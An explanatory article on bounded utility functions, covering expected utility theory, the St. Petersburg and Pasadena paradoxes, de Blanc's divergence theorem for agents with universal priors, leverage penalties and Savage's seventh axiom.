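# Bounded utility functions: why agents' rewards are confined to an interval, and how the choice of mapping changes what they do

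## What a bounded utility function is

In decision theory, a utility function assigns a number to each possible outcome. An agent that follows one picks the option whose outcomes have the highest average number, weighted by probability. The function is bounded when all its numbers lie between two finite limits. Philosophers and economists disagree about whether a rational agent's utility has to be bounded. Engineers who train artificial agents often confine the numbers to an interval because very large ones make learning unstable. In both settings, the bound affects which risks the agent takes.

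Suppose an agent wants as much as it can get of some good, say doses of a vaccine, and has to choose one of three options.

| Option | What the agent gets | Average number of units |
|---|---|---|
| A | 10 units for certain | 10 |
| B | a half chance of 30 units, otherwise nothing | 15 |
| C | a 1% chance of 10,000 units, otherwise nothing | 100 |

An agent whose utility is linear in units, meaning each extra unit adds the same utility, picks C and ends up with nothing 99 times out of 100. Someone can pick A without making an arithmetic mistake, because they have different preferences, which a different utility function describes.

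### Outcomes, lotteries and expected utility

An outcome is a way things may turn out, complete in every respect that matters to the agent's preferences. "30 units" is shorthand for an outcome. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice* (2022), a monetary outcome is strictly the person's total fortune, and other outcomes include the whole world the person ends up in. The shorthand can mislead because the same prize can leave two people in very different positions. In an example Daniel Bernoulli gave in 1738, it may be sensible for a rich man to pay 9,000 ducats for a half chance of 20,000, but not for a pauper.

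A lottery is a probability distribution over outcomes. B is a lottery with two outcomes, and A is the limiting case in which one outcome has probability 1. To find the expected utility of a lottery, multiply the utility of each outcome by its probability and add up the results:

EU(L) = p₁·u(x₁) + p₂·u(x₂) + … + pₙ·u(xₙ)

If u(x) = x, the expected utilities of A, B and C are the averages in the table. Any other u will generally give different expected utilities, and may also change the order of the three options.

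### Where the numbers come from

Theorists can justify attaching numbers to preferences because an agent's choices under uncertainty reveal more than how it ranks outcomes. According to the history in *Belief, Desire, and Rational Choice*, Frank Ramsey noticed this in 1926, and John von Neumann rediscovered the idea and published a simpler version with Oskar Morgenstern in 1944. The idea answers a group of theorists known as ordinalists, who held that preferences are only rankings, which would make an "average utility" meaningless.

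Their theorem requires an agent's preferences between lotteries to meet four conditions. The agent must either prefer one of any two lotteries or be indifferent between them (completeness). If it prefers X to Y and Y to Z, it must also prefer X to Z (transitivity), and there must be some probability at which a gamble between X and Z is exactly as good to it as Y for certain (continuity). Finally, an outcome that two lotteries share with the same probability must not affect which one it prefers (independence). In an example from *Settling the Reward Hypothesis* (Bowling, Martin and colleagues, 2022), an agent that prefers an apple to a banana must also prefer a coin that pays an apple on heads and chocolate on tails to an identically weighted coin that pays a banana on heads and chocolate on tails.

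Von Neumann and Morgenstern proved that an agent's preferences meet these four conditions if and only if there is a utility function for which the agent always prefers the lottery with the higher expected utility. The agent doesn't have to calculate expected utilities, as long as its choices match those of an agent that chooses by calculating them.

Critics have attacked the conditions. Many people say they would not accept even a small chance of death in exchange for $10, which would violate continuity. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) replies that the same people would cross a street to pick up a $10 bill, which also carries a small risk of death. *Beyond Scalar Rewards* (Shakerinava, Ravanbakhsh and Oberman, 2025) recounts a known result about dropping continuity. An agent that meets the other three conditions still maximises an expected utility, but the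 utility may be a list of numbers. The agent then compares the first entries and looks at later ones only to break ties.

The theorem also gives a way to measure utility. Suppose someone prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam as a holiday destination. We offer them a lottery between Cardiff and Amsterdam, and adjust the chance of Cardiff until they are indifferent between the lottery and a sure trip to Bangkok. If that happens at a chance of 3/4, Bangkok has a utility of 0.75 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1.

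The choice of 0 and 1 was arbitrary, though. On a scale from 1 for Amsterdam to 5 for Cardiff, Bangkok would have a utility of 4, and this new function, u′ = 4u + 1, would predict every choice equally well. Any two utility functions that represent the same preferences are related by a positive affine map, which multiplies by a fixed positive number and then adds a fixed number. The conversion from Celsius to Fahrenheit is also a positive affine map.

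So only the relative sizes of the gaps between outcomes' utilities carry information, as with Bangkok's three quarters. A single utility value carries none on its own, and an agent with utilities between 0 and 1 does not care less about anything than an agent with utilities between 0 and 1,000.

### Why squeezing a utility function changes the preferences

Applying a strictly increasing map to the utilities preserves the ranking of sure outcomes, but it can change the ranking of lotteries, so it can do more than change the units. This can be illustrated with the umbrella example in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Normative Theories of Rational Choice*.

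The probability of rain is 0.6. A walker who takes an umbrella stays dry but has to carry it, which has utility 5. A walker who leaves it at home gets wet if it rains (utility 0) and otherwise stays dry with nothing to carry (utility 10). Taking the umbrella has expected utility 5 and leaving it has 0.4 × 10 = 4, so the walker takes it. If the three utilities change from 0, 5 and 10 to 2, 4 and 8, their order stays the same, but taking the umbrella now has expected utility 4 and leaving it has 0.6 × 2 + 0.4 × 8 = 4.4, so the walker leaves it at home.

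Only positive affine maps preserve the agent's ranking of all lotteries. In the holiday example, a map that preserves this ranking leaves the agent indifferent between Bangkok and a 3/4 chance of Cardiff, so Bangkok's utility must still be three quarters of the way from the third holiday's to Cardiff's. The same reasoning applies to any outcome ranked between two others. A map that preserves every such fraction is a straight line, and it must slope upwards because better outcomes must still have higher utilities.

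If a utility function u is unbounded, then a·u + b is also unbounded for any positive a, so no positive affine map can fit u into an interval. Any map that does must be nonlinear, and it will reverse the agent's preference between some sure outcome and some gamble. For example, mapping x to 1 − 1/(1+x) makes the agent that chose C choose A instead.

A utility function that is already bounded can be rescaled without changing any preferences. If its values run from −50 to 200, adding 50 and dividing by 250 brings them into the range from 0 to 1. An engineer might use the phrase "scaling utilities to the unit interval" both for this and for mapping an unbounded function into the same range, but the latter changes the agent's preferences.

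### Bounded above, bounded below, bounded

A utility function is bounded above if some finite number M exists such that u(x) ≤ M for every outcome x. It is bounded below if some finite m exists such that u(x) ≥ m for every outcome. It is bounded if both hold.

A utility function can be bounded on only one side. If an agent's utility is the number of units of a good it has, the lower bound is 0 and there is no upper bound. If an agent only wants to prevent injuries, and its utility is minus the number of people hurt, the upper bound is 0 and there is no lower bound. If an agent counts profits as positive and losses as negative, and neither has a limit, its utility is unbounded in both directions.

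Multiplying a utility function by a positive number and adding a constant never removes or creates a bound. Whether the function is bounded therefore depends on the agent's preferences, while the values of m and M depend on the choice of scale. Boundedness affects how an agent chooses between the sure 10 units of option A and a gamble that pays a prize with probability p and otherwise nothing. The linear agent will take the gamble at any positive p if the prize is large enough; at one chance in a million, any prize above 10 million units is enough. If an agent's utility is bounded above, there is always a positive probability below which no prize is good enough for it to take the gamble.

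The cut-off can exceed 90%. With u(x) = 1 − 1/(1+x), the sure 10 units have utility 10/11, or about 0.909. A 90% chance of any quantity has an expected utility below 0.9, so the agent prefers the sure 10 units even to a 90% chance of a trillion. This caution depends on how quickly the function rises, as well as on the bound. With u(x) = 1 − 1/(1 + x/1,000), which rises more slowly, the bound is still 1 but the cut-off for the same 10 units drops to just under 1%.

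Both of these agents always prefer more of the good. The value of 1 − 1/(1+x) is 0.5 at one unit, 0.9 at 9, 0.99 at 99 and 0.9999 at 9,999, and it keeps rising without ever reaching 1. Offered either a billion units or a billion and one, with certainty, the agent takes the extra unit. A bounded utility function can therefore rank infinitely many outcomes, each above the last. The bound limits utility, but it doesn't limit the amount of the good or require a point at which the agent stops wanting more.

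A utility function with diminishing returns can also be unbounded. The natural logarithm of 1 + x rises ever more slowly, and an agent with that utility needs about 10⁴³ units to reach a utility of 100, but with enough units its utility exceeds any given number. A risk-averse agent, which prefers a sure amount of a good to a gamble with the same average amount, may have a bounded or an unbounded utility function.

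A utility function can be unbounded even if every outcome has a finite utility. The linear agent's function is an example, because it has no largest value. An outcome of infinite value would violate the continuity condition, so the von Neumann–Morgenstern theorem excludes it. Unbounded utility causes problems in lotteries over infinitely many outcomes, because their expected utility can be infinite or undefined even when each outcome's utility is finite. *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI* (2009) proves this for one class of idealised agents. With finitely many outcomes, utility is always bounded, because a finite list of numbers has a largest and a smallest.

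### Utility, reward and return

Reinforcement learning is the branch of machine learning that studies agents that learn from trial and error. A reward is the number an agent receives at one time step, and the return is the sum of the rewards over time. The textbook chapter *Finite Markov Decision Processes* gives typical designs. A chess program gets +1 for a win, −1 for a loss and 0 for everything else. A robot in a maze gets −1 for every step before it escapes, so a faster escape gives a higher return.

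Discounting multiplies a reward that arrives k steps from now by γᵏ, where the discount factor γ is between 0 and 1. In an example from *Reinforcement Learning* (Murphy, 2024) with γ = 0.99, a reward of 1 counts for 0.86 if the agent needs 15 steps to reach it and 0.84 if it needs 17. When γ is below 1 and the rewards are bounded, the return stays finite even if the agent runs forever. For example, a reward of 1 at every step adds up to 1/(1 − γ), which is 100 for γ = 0.99.

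An agent that maximises its expected return is maximising expected utility, where the return is its utility. Bounding each reward therefore does not necessarily bound utility. In one version of a standard exercise, the agent balances a pole on a cart and gets +1 for every time step on which the pole stays up. No reward exceeds 1, but without discounting or a time limit, the return has no upper bound.

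Turning a utility function into a stream of rewards is less straightforward than the reverse. A utility function assigns a value to a whole history, the full record of what the agent observed and did. Bowling and colleagues note that the reward at each step can always be set to the change in utility that the step caused, but this reward may depend on everything that came before. For a reward that depends on the latest step alone, they need a fifth condition on preferences: putting the same step t in front of two histories must scale the strength of the agent's preference between them by a factor γ(t), whatever the two histories are. The utility of a history then equals the reward for its first step plus γ(t) times the utility of the rest. *Utility Theory for Sequential Decision Making* (2022) similarly shows that preferences can satisfy all four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions while no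 plain sum of rewards captures them.

Only some bounded utilities pass this test. If a robot collects empty cans and its utility for n cans is 1 − 1/(1+n), the first can adds 1/2, the second 1/6 and the third 1/12. No fixed reward per can reproduces these amounts, even with a fixed discount per can, so whatever computes the reward has to count the cans. If the utility is instead 1 − 1/2ⁿ, which has the same bound and also keeps rising, the cans add 1/2, 1/4, 1/8 and so on. A constant reward of 1/2 per can produces these amounts if each can collected halves the weight of all later ones and steps without a can leave it unchanged.

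## How unbounded utilities make expected values diverge

The expected utility of a lottery with infinitely many outcomes is an infinite series. If utility is unbounded, the series can grow without limit, or its total can depend on the order in which the agent adds the terms. The standard examples are coin games that nobody will ever offer, but an agent that gives some weight to every computable hypothesis about the world faces similar sums in every decision.

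### The St. Petersburg game

Nicolaus Bernoulli described a game of this type in a letter of 1713, and his cousin Daniel made it famous in 1738. In the version in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The St. Petersburg Paradox*, the player wins $2ⁿ if a fair coin, tossed repeatedly, first lands heads on toss n.

| First heads on toss | Probability | Prize | Probability × prize |
|---|---|---|---|
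| 1 | 1/2 | $2 | $1 |
| 2 | 1/4 | $4 | $1 |
| 3 | 1/8 | $8 | $1 |
| 10 | 1/1,024 | $1,024 | $1 |
| n | 1/2ⁿ | $2ⁿ | $1 |

Each possible value of n adds one dollar to the expected prize, so the expected prize is infinite. An agent whose utility is linear in money would pay any finite sum to play once, even though it has a three in four chance of winning $4 or less. It would also rather play than receive any prize the game can pay, because every prize is finite.

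Infinite expectations also make it impossible to rank some options by expected value. The philosopher Mark Colyvan's Petrograd game pays a dollar more than the St. Petersburg game no matter how the coin lands, so it is the better game. But both have an infinite expectation, so an agent that compares expectations has no reason to prefer the Petrograd game.

No bank could pay every possible prize, and this limit makes the average prize finite. If the bank has 2⁴⁰ dollars, about $1.1 trillion, and hands over everything when it owes more than that, the average prize is only $41. The philosopher Richard Jeffrey concluded that anyone who offers the real game is a liar. But as Alan Hájek and Michael Smithson pointed out in 2012, the player has to be completely certain that the bank can't pay. If the player thinks there is a one in a billion chance that the bank will keep its promise, each possible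 toss adds a billionth of a dollar to the average, so the average is still infinite.

### Why a logarithm is not enough

Daniel Bernoulli's solution was to average the utility of the money instead of the money itself. He took utility to be the logarithm of a person's wealth. For a player who owns nothing else, a prize of $2ⁿ then has utility n·ln 2, and the expected utility of the game is

ln 2 × (1/2 + 2/4 + 3/8 + 4/16 + …) = 2·ln 2 = ln 4

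This is the utility of a sure $4. Gabriel Cramér had suggested the square root ten years earlier, which makes the game worth a sure $5.83. *Evaluating gambles using dynamics* (2014) explains that the logarithm works here because it turns exponentially growing prizes into utilities that grow only linearly, and the probabilities halve quickly enough to keep the expected utility finite.

The economist and mathematician Karl Menger showed in 1934 that this depends on the prizes. If a utility function u is unbounded above, then for each n there is some prize xₙ with u(xₙ) ≥ 2ⁿ. If the game pays xₙ when the first heads comes on toss n, each term of the expected utility is at least (1/2ⁿ) × 2ⁿ = 1, so the sum is infinite again. This holds however slowly u rises, although a slower rise requires larger prizes.

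| Utility of $x | Prize for first heads on toss n | Prize for toss 10 |
|---|---|---|
| x | 2ⁿ | $1,024 |
| √x | 4ⁿ | $1,048,576 |
| log₁₀ x | 10^(2ⁿ) | a 1 followed by 1,024 zeros |

The logarithmic game is an example from the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy. Its prizes can be anything the agent values, so a limited supply of money does not stop the expected utility from diverging.

Menger's construction fails only if utility has an upper bound, because then no prize has utility 2ⁿ once 2ⁿ is above the bound. Cramér had already considered this solution too, writing that twenty million coins were worth no more to him than ten million, since ten million would satisfy all his desires. If utility equals money up to 2²⁴ dollars, about $16.8 million, and stays constant after that, the original game is worth $25. The first 24 tosses contribute a dollar each, and all later ones together contribute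 one more. *Relative Net Utility and the Saint Petersburg Paradox* (Muller and Marwala, 2019) describes a bound on utility or on the number of tosses as the most favoured explanation of the paradox.

In Menger's game, a player with wealth W receives W·e^(2ⁿ) − W, which raises the logarithm of their wealth by exactly 2ⁿ. The physicist Ole Peters objects in *Menger 1934 revisited* (2011) that Menger forgot the ticket price. The logarithm of wealth falls without limit as wealth approaches zero, so Bernoulli's rule never recommends spending everything on a ticket. Menger's game is also a bad example of recklessness, because even its smallest prize is about 6.4 times the player's wealth.

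The expected utility of the game is infinite at every price below the player's whole wealth, although Peters is right that a logarithmic agent will not pay just any price. Peters also discusses a milder game that pays e^(2ⁿ) dollars. Suppose a player with $1 million can buy a ticket to it for $999,999. The expected logarithm of the player's final wealth is infinite, so a player who follows Bernoulli's rule buys the ticket, despite a seven in eight chance of ending up with less than $3,000.

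### Sums that depend on their order

If utility is unbounded in both directions, the expectation may not even be infinite. Harris Nover and Alan Hájek introduced the Pasadena game in *Vexing expectations* (2004) to show this. The player again waits for the first heads. If it comes on an odd-numbered toss n, the player gains 2ⁿ/n units of utility, and if it comes on an even-numbered toss, the player loses 2ⁿ/n. Multiplying each payoff by its probability, 1/2ⁿ, gives

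1 − 1/2 + 1/3 − 1/4 + 1/5 − 1/6 + …

In this order, the total approaches ln 2, or about 0.69. Now put two negative terms after each positive one:

1 − 1/2 − 1/4 + 1/3 − 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/5 − 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Combining each positive term with the negative term right after it leaves

1/2 − 1/4 + 1/6 − 1/8 + 1/10 − 1/12 + …

Every term here is half the matching term of the original series, so the total is about 0.35, even though both sums use the same numbers once each.

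Adding the terms in a different order can give any other total. The positive terms alone add up to infinity, and the negative terms to minus infinity. To reach 100, we add positive terms until the total passes 100, then negative terms until it drops below 100, and repeat. The terms shrink towards zero, so the total settles at 100.

The order of the tosses has no special status when adding up the expected value. Nover and Hájek imagine the organisers writing the payoff for each result on a card, dropping the cards and stacking them in a different order. The game is still the same, because each result has the same payoff as before. Probability theory therefore leaves the expectation undefined when the gains and the losses both add up to infinity. As *Exceeding Expectations* (2018) points out, a theory that ranks options by expected value then permits either choice between the Pasadena game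 and a sure 100 units. It also cannot rank the Altadena game above the Pasadena game, even though the Altadena game pays a dollar more in every case.

Philosophers have tried to find a value for the Pasadena game anyway. Kenny Easwaran noted that if a player commits in advance to enough plays, the average payoff per play is almost certain to be close to ln 2, and he proposed this "weak expectation" as the value of a single play. Alexander (2011) argues from a modified game in *Expectations and choiceworthiness* that the weak expectation can be a very poor measure of what one play is worth. *Putting Expectations in Order* defends the view that decision theory should be sensitive to order, but also describes an Alternating St. Petersburg Game where this does not help. Gains and losses of 2ⁿ alternate in that game, so the terms of its expected value are +1, −1, +1, −1 and so on, and the running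 total switches between 1 and 0 forever.

The standard axioms do not determine the values of these games either. In *Complex Expectations*, Hájek and Nover (2008) report a proof by Terrence Fine that the axioms are consistent with any finite values for the St. Petersburg, Pasadena and Altadena games. An agent could even value the Pasadena game above the Altadena game without violating the axioms.

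A bounded utility function avoids all of these problems. Suppose |u(x)| ≤ M for every outcome x. Then for any lottery,

Σ pᵢ·|u(xᵢ)| ≤ M·Σ pᵢ = M

If every utility lies between −M and M, the absolute values of the terms in the expected-utility series have a finite sum. The series then converges to the same total in any order, so the expected utility exists and also lies between −M and M. Nover and Hájek nevertheless reject restricting decision theory to bounded utilities, and regard their paradox as unsolved.

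### The universal prior

An agent cannot avoid such games by giving them zero probability if it starts from the universal prior, which Ray Solomonoff introduced in 1964. A prior is the probability distribution an agent has before it sees any evidence. In Solomonoff's prior, every hypothesis is a computer program that generates predictions, and simpler programs get more weight. Wyeth and Hutter (2025), in *Value Under Ignorance in Universal Artificial Intelligence*, give the conventional weight of a hypothesis as 2^(−K), where K is its Kolmogorov complexity, the length in bits of the shortest program for it. A 10-bit hypothesis has weight 1/1,024, and a 20-bit hypothesis has weight of about one in a million.

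Theorists like this prior because it never rules out a computable pattern and because predictors that use it learn quickly. *Bad Universal Priors and Notions of Optimality* (2015) cites a theorem that when such a predictor is given any computable sequence of zeros and ones, the number of wrong predictions is at most a fixed multiple of the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. AIXI, a mathematical model of an ideal learning agent, uses a version of this prior.

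The size of a number can grow much faster than the length of its description. In a common programming language, "10\*\*10\*\*100" means a 1 followed by 10¹⁰⁰ zeros. The expression is 11 characters, or 88 bits, so including it in a hypothesis divides the weight by about 3 × 10²⁶. If the hypothesis is that some action will produce this many units of a good, a linear agent multiplies a probability with a few dozen zeros after the decimal point by a utility with 10¹⁰⁰ zeros.

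If the prior includes hypotheses about random events, as Wyeth and Hutter's does, it includes Menger's game. A short program can toss a simulated coin until it lands heads on toss n, search for an outcome with utility of at least 2ⁿ, and produce that outcome. This works for any computable utility function unbounded above. The program is finite, so its weight is positive, and an infinite expectation multiplied by a positive weight is still infinite.

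### De Blanc's theorem

In *Convergence of Expected Utilities with Algorithmic Probability Distributions* (2007), the mathematician Peter de Blanc proved that the problem does not depend on random hypotheses. His agent faces an environment that takes a whole number as input and returns a whole number as output, which can be thought of as an action and its result. The agent has tried finitely many inputs and is considering a new one, k. Its hypotheses include every computable function f that fits the results so far, each with a probability p(f). The expected utility of k is the sum of p(f)·U(f(k)) over all hypotheses.

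De Blanc makes two assumptions:

- There is a computable function p̄ that gives a positive lower bound on the probability of each hypothesis, based on its program. The universal prior meets this condition, because a hypothesis with a program of L bits has a weight of at least 2^(−L).
- There is an unbounded computable function Ū such that |U(y)| ≥ |Ū(y)| for every result y. U itself does not have to be computable. If it is computable and unbounded, it can serve as its own Ū.

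The proof starts by defining a function B that grows extremely fast. If all computer programs are numbered 0, 1, 2 and so on, B(x) is the largest output that any program from 0 to x gives for the input k, leaving out programs that never finish. B resembles the Busy Beaver numbers, which Tibor Radó introduced in 1962 and which outgrow every computable function. De Blanc shows that for any computable function f, B(x) is greater than f(x) for infinitely many x.

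Suppose this were false for some f. Then adding a large enough constant to f would give a computable function F that is greater than B everywhere. The recursion theorem from computability theory lets a program use its own number in its calculations, so some program m outputs F(m) whatever its input. But m is one of the programs from 0 to m, so B(m) is at least F(m), which contradicts F being greater than B everywhere.

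De Blanc then turns each program n into a hypothesis G(n) about the environment. For inputs the agent has already tried, G(n) returns the results the agent saw. For any other input k, it runs program n on k and searches for the first result y for which |Ū(y)| is at least as large as the program's output. The search always succeeds because Ū is computable and unbounded. As long as program n finishes, G(n) fits all the evidence, and the utility it predicts for k is at least as large, in absolute value, as the output of program n.

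The last step compares these utilities with the probabilities. Let q(x) be the largest value of 1/p̄(G(n)) for any n up to x, rounded up to a whole number. A computer can work out q, so B(x) ≥ q(x) for infinitely many x. For each such x, let n be the program that produced B(x). If U is the utility that G(n) predicts for k and p is the probability of G(n), then

|U| ≥ B(x) ≥ q(x) ≥ 1/p̄(G(n)) ≥ 1/p

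and therefore p·|U| ≥ 1. For example, if the hypothesis has a probability of one in a trillion, it predicts a utility of at least a trillion or at most minus a trillion. B has no upper limit, so infinitely many different hypotheses have this property. In a convergent series the terms must shrink towards zero, so this series does not converge.

Bounded utilities always have finite expectations, so de Blanc concludes that, under such a prior, the expected utilities of a computable utility function converge if and only if the function is bounded. This holds for every input the agent has not yet tried, so choosing a cautious new action does not avoid the problem.

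His 2009 paper, *Convergence of Expected Utility for Universal AI*, covers agents that act and observe repeatedly. Such an agent chooses between policies, which specify what to do after every possible history, and its utility depends on the whole infinite sequence of its observations. Suppose that for any level, however high, a computer can certify from some finite stretch of observations that utility exceeds it. Then every policy's expected utility is +∞ or undefined. If a computer can certify arbitrarily low utilities in the same way, every policy's expected utility is −∞ or undefined. If it can do both, every policy's expected utility is undefined.

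Learning more does not make the agent's expected utilities converge. The theorem holds after any finite history, provided that utility is still unbounded over the ways the history could continue. The hypotheses in the proof predict everything the agent has seen so far, and Bayes' rule never lowers the probability of a hypothesis that predicted the evidence with certainty.

Later work on these agents has kept utility bounded, sometimes through a condition that implies boundedness. Wyeth and Hutter extend AIXI to utility functions other than a sum of rewards, but require them to be continuous, meaning that a long enough beginning of an infinite history determines its utility to within any chosen margin. If there are finitely many possible actions and observations at each step, as in their model, every continuous utility function is bounded.

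### Changing the hypotheses or the utility function

De Blanc's 2009 paper lists several ways to avoid the theorem besides bounding utility. One is to let utility depend on the world itself instead of the agent's observations. He calls the restriction to observations perhaps the most questionable assumption in the paper, because people care about their families and not just about what they see of them. Without that assumption the theorem no longer applies, but expected utilities would probably still diverge, because a short program can describe a world with an enormous number of happy families as easily as an enormous number on a screen.

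The agent could also consider fewer hypotheses. Limiting how long the programs may run would not stop the divergence, because a program of n bits can quickly print n² digits, which make a number around 10^(n²), while its weight falls only to about 2^(−n). The agent could instead rule out all worlds that contain more than a fixed amount of what it values, which would bound its utility over the outcomes it considers possible. But if it lived in a larger world, it could never find out, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero.

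An uncomputable utility function can also fall outside the theorem. De Blanc's example is an agent whose utility for a sequence of observations is the sequence's Kolmogorov complexity. This utility has no upper limit, but a program cannot produce a sequence much more complex than the program itself, so high utilities come only from long programs. De Blanc states that the expected utility is finite.

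The expected complexity is finite under the sample prior in the paper, which halves the weight at each step down a numbered list of programs. The millionth program on the list gets a weight of 2^(−1,000,000), although it may be only 20 bits long. Under the usual prior, with weights of 2^(−K), the expected complexity is infinite. This prior gives each number n a weight of at least some fixed fraction of 1/(n·(log n)²), because the latter weights form a computable distribution. Most numbers near n take about log₂ n bits to describe, so the expected complexity is at least a fixed fraction of the sum of 1/(n·log n), which is infinite.

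Few goals are like this example. If an agent wants vaccine doses, for instance, a computer can count them, and the count is an unbounded computable function, as the theorem requires.

A simpler idea is to consider only finitely many outcomes, for example by ignoring very small probabilities. In 1777 the naturalist Buffon suggested ignoring any probability of 1/10,000 or less, because a healthy man of 56 ignores a risk of about that size of dying within a day. This ends the St. Petersburg game after 13 tosses and makes it worth $13. With a threshold of one in a million, it is worth $19. The rule also gives odd results for events with many possible outcomes. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes that a pack of 52 cards has about 8 × 10⁶⁷ possible orders, so every order is improbable enough to ignore, even though one always comes up.

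If an agent with a universal prior stops adding up expected utility after some number of hypotheses, the total depends heavily on where it stops. De Blanc's proof works equally well with 1,000·q or 1,000,000·q in place of q, so the series contains arbitrarily large terms. One more hypothesis can outweigh all the earlier ones combined, so the agent's choice between two actions could depend entirely on the cut-off.

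### Penalising high stakes

Another approach is to assign lower probabilities to hypotheses with higher stakes. A leverage penalty divides a hypothesis's prior probability by the number of people whose fate the agent would decide if the hypothesis were true. The idea came up in discussions of Pascal's mugging, in which a stranger promises an astronomical benefit in return for a few dollars. The argument for the penalty is that in a world of N people, very few can decide what happens to all N, so someone who does not yet know which person they are should put their chance of being one of those few at roughly 1/N.

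The penalty does not work on its own. If the agent gives a probability proportional to 1/N to being able to save N people, for every N, then each of these possibilities contributes the same amount to its expected utility, and there are infinitely many of them. The sum converges if the agent also keeps the penalty for complexity. A hypothesis then contributes

2^(−K) × (1/N) × N = 2^(−K)

and these weights add up to at most 1. Such a prior escapes de Blanc's theorem because it violates his first assumption. The stakes in his proof grow faster than any computable function, so a probability that shrinks in proportion to them eventually falls below any positive computable bound.

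An agent with this prior can still learn that it has a lot of influence, but only as much as its evidence can support. To overcome a penalty of 10⁸⁰, roughly the number of atoms in the observable universe, it needs about 266 bits of evidence. If the stakes are 10^(10¹⁰⁰) people, it needs more than 3 × 10¹⁰⁰ bits. At a million bits per second, its senses would take in only about 3 × 10¹⁵ bits in a century, so the agent could never come to believe in stakes of that size, even if they were real.

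However, the agent may act on such a claim without believing it. Suppose the stranger does something a billion times more likely if the offer is genuine, such as tearing open the sky. The probability that the stranger can save N people rises from 1/N to a billion divided by N, which is still negligible, but the expected number of lives saved rises from one to a billion, so the agent pays. *What is so wrong with the dogmatic solution to recklessness* argues that the most promising justification for refusing such offers is extreme confidence that they are false, but concedes that an agent with a prior of this kind may still take some long-shot gambles.

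The argument for the penalty also covers only some of the hypotheses that cause trouble. It does not cover a world in which N people are in the same ordinary situation as the agent, reason the same way and make the same choice. None of them has special influence over the others, so there is no reason to divide by N. But the stakes are still proportional to N if the agent takes all the matching choices into account.

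### Unbounded utilities with well-behaved beliefs

An agent with an unbounded utility function can still have a finite expected utility if it considers very good and very bad outcomes sufficiently unlikely. Expected utility is finite whenever Σ pᵢ·|u(xᵢ)| is finite, that is, when u is integrable with respect to the probabilities. For example, if an agent gets n units with probability 1/2ⁿ, for n = 1, 2, 3 and so on, the utility function u(n) = n is unbounded but the expected utility is 2.

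If two lotteries have finite expected utility, so does a coin toss between them. Finite expected utility also stays finite when the agent learns that an event with positive probability has happened. The four von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions involve mixing only two lotteries at a time, so an agent that considers only lotteries with finite expected utility can satisfy all four with an unbounded utility function.

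A mixture of infinitely many lotteries can have an infinite expectation even if each lottery's expectation is finite. The St. Petersburg game, for example, gives a half chance of $2, a quarter chance of $4, an eighth chance of $8 and so on forever. Each prize adds $1 to the expectation, so the total is infinite. Agents can face infinite mixtures outside gambling too. A parent's choices affect how a child will act in infinitely many possible situations, and the parent's lottery over all of them may have infinitely many outcomes even if each situation has only finitely many.

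Ordinary uncertainty about the size of the universe may be enough to make an expected value diverge. If the probability that at least N happy people exist falls no faster than 1/N, the expected number of happy people is infinite. An agent that can compare only lotteries with finite expectations cannot hold this belief and still rank its options by how many happy people it expects. It also has no preferences about a St. Petersburg game, even in a thought experiment, which is a stronger restriction than believing the game will never happen.

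Under the universal prior, a computable utility function has a finite expected value only if it is bounded. A defender of unbounded utility can reject that prior and argue that a long St. Petersburg game is less likely than its short description suggests. That may be true, but the defender then needs a reason, other than wanting finite expected values, to think that simple hypotheses become so improbable when the stakes are high.

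## Whether rational preferences must be bounded

Preferences aren't irrational just because they produce divergent sums that make expected utilities hard to calculate. A stronger case for a bound would be that unbounded preferences conflict with principles of rational choice that most decision theorists already accept, and several arguments try to show that they do. All of these arguments involve either gambles with infinitely many possible results or infinitely many separate bets, so a defender of unbounded utility can exclude such cases or weaken the principles.

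### Savage's seventh axiom

The von Neumann–Morgenstern conditions permit unbounded utility, but they don't guarantee that an agent will rank lotteries with infinitely many outcomes by expected utility.

In 1954 the statistician Leonard Savage published a system that derives both probabilities and utilities from the agent's preferences, whereas von Neumann and Morgenstern take probabilities as given. Savage's agent chooses between acts, each of which assigns an outcome to every possible state of the world. Carrying an umbrella, for example, leads to one outcome if it rains and another if it doesn't. Savage counts every such assignment as an act, even if it has infinitely many outcomes, and requires the agent to rank all acts.

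Savage's first six axioms, P1 to P6, ensure that the agent ranks acts with finitely many outcomes by expected utility. The seventh, P7, extends this to acts with infinitely many outcomes. As Wakker (2020) states it in *Fishburn's (1970) P7 Implies Savage's (1954) P7*, an agent that likes an act f at least as much as every possible outcome of another act g must like f at least as much as g. For example, someone who likes $100 at least as much as any prize in a raffle should like $100 at least as much as a raffle ticket. The same must hold when "at most" replaces "at least", and when the agent considers only the states in which some event happens.

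This rules out unbounded utility. Suppose an agent with linear utility is offered the St. Petersburg game, G, which pays 2ⁿ units if the first heads comes on toss n. A second game, G⁺, is the same except that it pays 4 units instead of 2 if the first toss is heads.

1. Suppose we cut G short, so that it pays nothing after toss N. The shortened game has finitely many outcomes and an expected utility of N.
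2. G is at least as good as the shortened game. The two differ only after toss N, where every prize in G is better than nothing, so P7 ranks G at least as high there.
3. This holds for every N, so the agent prefers G to any fixed prize, however large.
4. Every prize in G⁺ is a fixed prize, so the agent prefers G to each of them. By P7, it must like G at least as much as G⁺.
5. But G⁺ pays more than G if the first toss is heads and the same otherwise, so the other axioms require the agent to prefer G⁺.

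Steps 4 and 5 contradict each other. The same argument works for any utility function that is unbounded above, though the prizes must be larger if utility rises slowly. A mirror-image argument works for any utility function that is unbounded below.

Savage did not realise at first that his axioms had this consequence, and Peter Fishburn published a proof in 1970. Fishburn used a slightly weaker version of P7, which applies only if the agent strictly prefers f to every outcome of g. The preferences in the argument above are all strict, so his version is enough. Wakker shows that the two versions are equivalent given P1, P2 and P6. If an agent violated Savage's version, making the act it prefers slightly worse on a small event would turn the weak preferences into strict ones, and the agent would then violate Fishburn's version too.

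An agent could drop P7, but the remaining axioms would no longer ensure that expected utility describes its choices between infinite gambles. *Utility need not be bounded* proposes changing the set of acts instead. Some functions have no integral, but mathematicians don't bound the real numbers for that reason. Similarly, the proposal limits the acts rather than the utilities, starting with simple acts and adding only those that simple acts approach in a well-behaved way. The revised axioms are then consistent with unbounded utilities. The St. Petersburg game has a restricted status, and a version in which every other prize is a loss does not count as an act.

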